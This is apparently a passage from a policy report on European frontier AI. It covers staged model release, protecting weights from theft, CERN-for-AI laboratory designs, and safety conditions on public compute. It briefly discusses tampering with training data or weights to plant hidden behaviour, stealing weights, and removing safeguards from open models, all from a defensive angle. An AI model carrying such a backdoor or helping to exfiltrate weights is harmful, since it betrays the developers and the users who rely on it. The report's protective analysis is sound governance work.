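Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose a graded system in which a developer earns the right to publish a model by showing that it is safe enough. They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. The developer would present a safety case, which makes a precise claim and supports it with test results and an argument. The claim might be, for example, that the model gives novices no useful help with known toxins.

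Models below the thresholds would remain open to everyone. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a closed environment, without obtaining the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

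Z.ai has tried a simple version of staged release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for two weeks of safety evaluation and then published the weights. This gave the partners a short head start but did not restrict access after that. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent software flaws, but not to update most of the affected machines.

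Before its tests begin, EUROPA would need a rule on who can delay publication and on what evidence. The competition's conditions, as Cineca lists them, require open weights and compliance with the AI Act, but they do not cover what happens if safety tests show that publication would be too dangerous. If Domyn had to choose between failing to deliver the competition's main promise and releasing a model it had doubts about, it would have a strong reason to interpret the test results in favour of release.

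Open-source advocates object that secrecy often protects companies more than the public. Baker recalls that people thought Firefox's open development made it less secure, yet volunteers found flaws and helped fix them. She also saw trusted software companies put convenience and profit well ahead of their customers' safety, where outsiders could not see it. Her experience is a good reason to publish code, test results and information about training data, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of a dangerous model. A browser's developers can fix a flaw and send everyone an update, but an attacker who wants a model's hacking skills will keep using the old copy.

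A second objection is that restrictions would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that they would leave the strongest AI to groups that can afford to train it or are willing to steal it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls because of speculative risks. Europeans waited months for Mythos, so they have reason to take this objection seriously. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* adds that independent researchers need models to be open in order to study the models' risks.

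Letting approved users download the weights would partly answer these objections. A European cyber agency with its own copy would not depend on the developer's continued permission, and researchers could study the weights directly. But approval would have to be fast, since a company under attack cannot wait months. Small firms and little-known researchers would probably still find it harder to get access than large institutions.

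### Protecting weights from theft

Every approved download also creates another place from which someone could steal the model. If 20 institutions each had an independent 1% chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A developer that keeps the only copies has fewer places to protect, but a frontier model would still be valuable enough to attract foreign intelligence services.

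The usual measure of a developer's security is a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attackers that the developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
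| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A closed European frontier model would need at least level 4. The theft of Mistral's source code in May suggests that European developers need better security even against weaker attackers.

One useful defence is to limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need 74 days at one megabit a second, which would give security staff much more time to notice. The limit would hardly affect ordinary users of the model, because sending text uses very little data.

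Shared research supercomputers are a poor place to keep model weights secret. Many outside users run their own programs on EuroHPC JU's machines. In May 2020 intruders with stolen logins got into several European research supercomputers, and operators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took machines offline. The intruders apparently wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a thief looking for model weights could start in the same way. There is no public sign that EuroHPC JU has set a level on RAND's security scale for its sites.

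Theft matters less for EUROPA, since it will publish its weights anyway, but a thief could use the model before the safety tests were finished. Tampering would be worse, because someone who secretly altered the training data or the weights could plant a hidden behaviour in every copy that European authorities later installed. An open model therefore still needs secure training machines and a reliable way for users to check that their copy is genuine.

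The European Commission wants gigafactories to be "immune to foreign interference" and to keep proprietary models under exclusive EU oversight. It explains this mainly in terms of European standards and jurisdiction, which help against a foreign court order but not against a hacker or a bribed employee. Operators that depend on many outside customers will also find it difficult to isolate their machines as thoroughly as a state secret would require.

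The Centre for Future Generations recommends building a high-security sovereign data centre. One well-isolated site for the few models that Europe decides not to publish would be easier to defend than seven commercial sites. Domyn's planned supercomputer is a doubtful alternative because the company is building it with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates (Domyn, 2026). EuroHPC has not yet chosen any gigafactory, so it could still negotiate a separate high-security area at one of them before construction begins.

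## Programmes designed to put safety first

A high-security site would protect European models from theft, but it would not make them safer. Some researchers want a public laboratory to study how to make advanced AI reliable and then build AI that way, so that Europe gains capability and safety from the same work. Many such plans are called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. On 2 December 2026, seven governments launched a laboratory that resembles some of these proposals.

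### What people mean by a CERN for AI

The name "CERN for AI" has no fixed meaning. According to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*, Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association asked for a European CERN for AI in 2021 because he worried about dependence on American models. By 2025 the Commission was comparing its gigafactories to CERN.

Others use "CERN for AI" to mean AI for scientists. The Commission's scientific advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. The closest current equivalent is RAISE, a Commission scheme through which companies and foundations give researchers models, data and computing time. Under RAISE, Mistral and CERN itself are to build what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics, according to The Brussels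 Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen and his colleague Morten Irgens think such schemes dilute the idea. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they call for a single centre with its own staff, computers and long-term public money. Others use the name for an international institute that tests models, or for a joint project to train frontier models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, favours a version of the idea, but admits in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that his definition doesn't specify the project's goal, its member countries or whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies.

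A government can support a CERN for AI without agreeing to any safety work. The project could, for example, build a model for physicists or a gigafactory that serves whoever rents time on it.

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares frontier AI to particle physics. Progress in particle physics came to depend on the size of the accelerator. The cost outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so governments pooled their money. Frontier AI also depends on very large machines that few can afford.

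Most of the differences between CERN and a shared AI laboratory would make the AI laboratory harder to run. CERN's research has little military value, so rival states can take part and scientists can publish nearly everything. A frontier model can help to attack an enemy's computers, so the AI laboratory's members would have to guard it against spies and decide which results to keep secret. Every secret would make the laboratory less useful to outside researchers.

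AI also advances much faster. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, in five years they will use about 3,000 times as much compute as they do now (5^5 = 3,125). If governments spent five years negotiating over a machine, it would be far too small by the time it opened.

Physicists who need a large accelerator have few alternatives to public laboratories, because no company offers one, but AI researchers can find bigger computers and much higher pay at private companies. The comparison between the two fields works best for safety research whose results everyone can share, and worst for training frontier models.

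### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed European plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It proposes an institution to develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and apply it to problems such as managing power grids. The EU, member governments and companies would provide €30–35 billion over the first three years. Trusted countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, could join from the start.

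The director of each research programme would have three months to refine a plan and defend it before independent experts. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years. Universities and companies across Europe would do the less sensitive work, while in-house teams at a secure site would handle research that could also help attackers.

Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for basic research, because they expect the money to go to quick results otherwise. If the whole budget went on computing and staff, this minimum would be €7.5–8.75 billion over three years, a very large sum for publicly funded safety research. But their definition of basic research includes improving reasoning and factual accuracy as well as interpretability. Commercial developers already work on reasoning and accuracy because customers want them, so the 25% rule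 does not guarantee any particular amount for preventing severe harm.

The institution would publish the weights of its less dangerous models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous to itself while selling access to them. Petropoulos and colleagues think these sales could bring in more than the research costs. The institution would earn income from its most dangerous models, which is a reason to have someone else decide on their release.

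A board of political representatives from the member countries would make the biggest release decisions by a supermajority, weighted partly by each country's contribution. Independent experts would advise the board, help write the safety framework and check that staff followed it, but they could not block a release. Giving them the power to delay a release and publish their reasons would make the design much stronger.

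The Centre for Future Generations later applied similar ideas to the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission were then planning as a well-funded non-profit. It advised the founders to focus on models that people can understand and control, to move computing power and data to the most promising projects, and to protect sensitive research. It also wanted a leader with both technical and political skill, and decisions that did not require unanimous consent. The think tank argued that a non-profit can be patient because it does not have to release models to survive. However, the founders planned to hand successful projects over to private investors, so a project would lose this protection once it had something to sell.

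By 2026 the Centre for Future Generations had lowered its ambitions. Its *AI Preparedness* accepts that Europe is unlikely to match the best American and Chinese models. It still calls for an institution with frontier-scale computers, but mainly to try approaches that the leading companies neglect because they all follow similar research strategies. The newer plan is better for safety, because a laboratory that explores different methods puts less pressure on the leading companies than one that tries to overtake them.

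### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too little money to compete alone, build frontier models together. Its co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people who work at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can train one jointly and each pay for its own use. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures cover one run or one cluster and leave out salaries and failed experiments, which partly explains why they are so far below Leicht's $500 billion for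 a whole project.

In the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about the supply of researchers and chips. They note that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return. They also expected five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, but EuroHPC has yet to choose a site.

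Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and would license the models according to their contributions. Safety would come mainly from the project's values. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who distrust secretive companies, and that those companies would become more careful in order to retain researchers. This could help a little, but the blueprint contains no rule on testing and leaves members to decide later whether to publish the models.

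One of the project's claimed benefits could also make it less safe. Abecassis and colleagues note that countries with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from the rest of the world. Those countries would have the same difficulty agreeing to withhold a model that tests had shown to be dangerous.

### The American-led rival

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost of an American-led project and get access according to what they contribute. The computers would be in the United States, American agencies would guard them, and the US government would probably take the final decisions after consulting the others.

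The partnership would begin with a pilot training run and expand if it succeeded. It would then absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would give it priority over other buyers. Safety would come from having no close rival, which also makes the leader more careful in the race model. Belfield adds that a government would struggle to hide a training run from its own partners, and that the partners could reassure adversaries by sharing some test results.

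Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a single national project for safety, legitimacy and three other qualities. He ranks it second for security, because more partners mean more possible spies, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, made in September 2024. In June 2026 the US government cut its allies off from Fable 5 without warning, which makes it harder to believe they would have much say in a joint project. Belfield thinks the allies could bargain for better terms by threatening to build their own model with ASML's machines and East Asian chips, though he doubts the threat would be fully credible.

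This design has the best safety argument of the three, because it would remove competitors instead of adding one, but it also gives Europe the least control.

### The laboratory that seven governments launched

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with the Commission's support. It is probably the non-profit laboratory that was due in early 2026 under the name Frontier AI Initiative. Private partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The governments are also considering providing 100 million GPU hours a year. Work should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do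 technologicznej szarży*.

A hundred million processor-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If they were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 1.4×10^26 FLOP in a year. That is about eleven times the estimate for EUROPA but less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, and the laboratory will divide this computing time among many projects.

A consortium of the participating states will own the laboratory, which will choose its own staff and projects. The founders want it to study models of the physical world, new ways for machines to learn, and tools for science. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* had earlier listed reinforcement learning and AI agents among the priorities. None of these accounts lists safety research, although such work could produce safer methods. The founders have not yet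 decided how to license the models.

| | Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Oxford blueprint | American-led partnership | European Future AI Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI and useful applications | Joint frontier models | Frontier models for allies | New kinds of AI and new companies |
| Members | EU and EEA states, with partners such as Britain | Mid-sized AI powers | US, allies and companies | Seven EU states, open to more |
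| Funding | €30–35 billion over three years | Shared, no total given | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Over €1 billion in money and services |
| Control over models | Board of member governments | Members, on terms they have yet to agree | Mainly the US government | Not settled |
| Safety mechanism | Safety framework, staged release, 25% for basic research | Commitment to responsible development | No close rival, testing throughout | None announced |

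### Access to models without owning them

Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, has become one of the world's best testers of frontier models by examining other developers' models before release. It has done this without training a frontier model itself, so Europe may not need its own for safety research.

The access researchers need depends on their question. To test whether a model can help an attacker, they have to use it, preferably in a version that does not refuse requests. To study a model's internals, they need its weights, and anyone can download those of a near-frontier model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. To learn how training produces bad behaviour, they must train many models, but most of these can be small.

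Checking that a new, safer design still works at full scale is the only kind of work that clearly requires a frontier-sized training run. Even then, an existing developer could do the run if willing. The safety case for a European frontier model is therefore narrow, but it would be stronger if developers stopped publishing capable models or if results from small models proved misleading.

Access has a serious weakness because someone else can refuse it. The British institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. Chatham House warns that a CERN-like body for safety would need privileged access to the companies' best models. The AI Office's new powers to examine models give the EU an advantage, but those powers exist to enforce the law and would not give academics years of access to a model for research.

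The Centre for Future Generations argues that its proposed institution should not be a testing body, because Britain and the AI Office already have one. The argument is reasonable, since testing can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to build a safe one. But Europe could expand testing within months, while a new laboratory would take years to produce results.

### Safety conditions on public compute

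Governments can also influence safety through programmes they have already started. They are giving developers computing time and money, and in return could ask for a published safety framework, outside testing before release, a fixed share of compute for safety research, and a minimum standard of security.

| Condition | Frontier AI Grand Challenge | SPRIND's competition | Gigafactories | AI Act and Code, for models with systemic risk |
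|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | None announced | None announced | None announced | Sent to the AI Office, public summary in some cases |
| Outside testing before release | None announced | None announced | None announced | Yes, with exceptions |
| Share of compute for safety research | None announced | None announced | None announced | No |
| Security standard | None announced | None announced | Cybersecurity counts in the award, no set level announced | Yes |

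*EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) mentions no safety conditions for the Grand Challenge, and the AI Act's safety duties may not apply to EUROPA's model. The winners' contracts may include safety conditions that the announcements do not mention. If they do not, attaching safety conditions to compute would fill a gap for smaller models and for models that developers use internally or sell to armies.

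Reserving compute for safety research would slow a developer down less than it might seem. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the delay from giving up a share of one's compute is

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share)) ÷ ln 5.

Giving up 10% loses about 24 days of progress, and giving up 25% loses about 65. Deciding what counts as "safety research" is the harder problem, because a developer could use the term for almost any work on reliability. The funder would need to name the subjects, such as detecting deception or making safeguards harder to remove, and have outsiders check how the developer used the time.

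SPRIND could add safety conditions most easily, because it pays its teams in stages. Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro* reports that up to ten teams get as much as €3 million each in the first stage, up to six get €8 million each in the second, and up to three get €15.5 million each in the third. A first-stage award is too small to pay for a full safety team, so SPRIND could require a short safety plan in the first stage, tests for dangerous capabilities in the second, and outside testing and strong security in the third.

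EuroHPC has less time to influence EUROPA, which will no longer need public computers once it has trained its model. EuroHPC could release the computing time in stages and withhold the last portion until outside testers have finished. At the gigafactories, strict conditions on every customer would drive some to other data centres, so EuroHPC could first apply them to the hours it buys itself. The new seven-country laboratory offers the best opportunity, because its advisory committee has yet to help write the rules for sharing public compute.

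### Whether safety would stay first

Sceptics expect safety to lose priority once a laboratory has to show results. Petropoulos and colleagues want their institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day, but to be ready to advance the frontier responsibly only "one day". Hürriyet Daily News describes the new seven-country project as a way to foster start-ups, and reports it alongside Macron's promise to win the AI race. The leading American laboratories had strong commercial reasons to weaken their safety promises, and a public laboratory would have political ones. Founders can make such promises harder to weaken by writing the safety share and the release rules into the laboratory's statutes and requiring a supermajority to change them.

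Shared government is also slow. If each of seven governments independently approved a decision on time 90% of the time, all seven would do so only 48% of the time (0.9^7), and all 27 EU members only 6%. Belfield fears deadlock even with majority or weighted voting, which is one reason he expects the United States to keep the final say. The director should control hiring and purchases, because a laboratory that needs seven signatures to hire a researcher will lose the researcher. The members should control major releases, since requiring several signatures is a useful safeguard against publishing a dangerous model.

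A safer model also changes little if few people use it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version would be a laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders, and that its models would do little for safety. The post argues that the most helpful version, a pause in which the leading companies merged their projects, is unrealistic. It recommends an international treaty banning the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

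Supporters reply that trustworthiness attracts customers. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations which trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. That finding does not show that customers would choose a more trustworthy model over a more capable one, and OpenRouter's figures suggest that they pay mostly for capability.

A public laboratory could still matter, even without customers of its own, if other developers adopted its methods. For example, a way of training open models so that users could not easily remove their safeguards would be valuable to Mistral and Z.ai as well as to EUROPA. The LessWrong post assumes that the main obstacles to safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will. That is probably true of precautions that developers already know how to take, but nobody yet knows how to make an open model's safeguards permanent, so a treaty could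 not simply require it.
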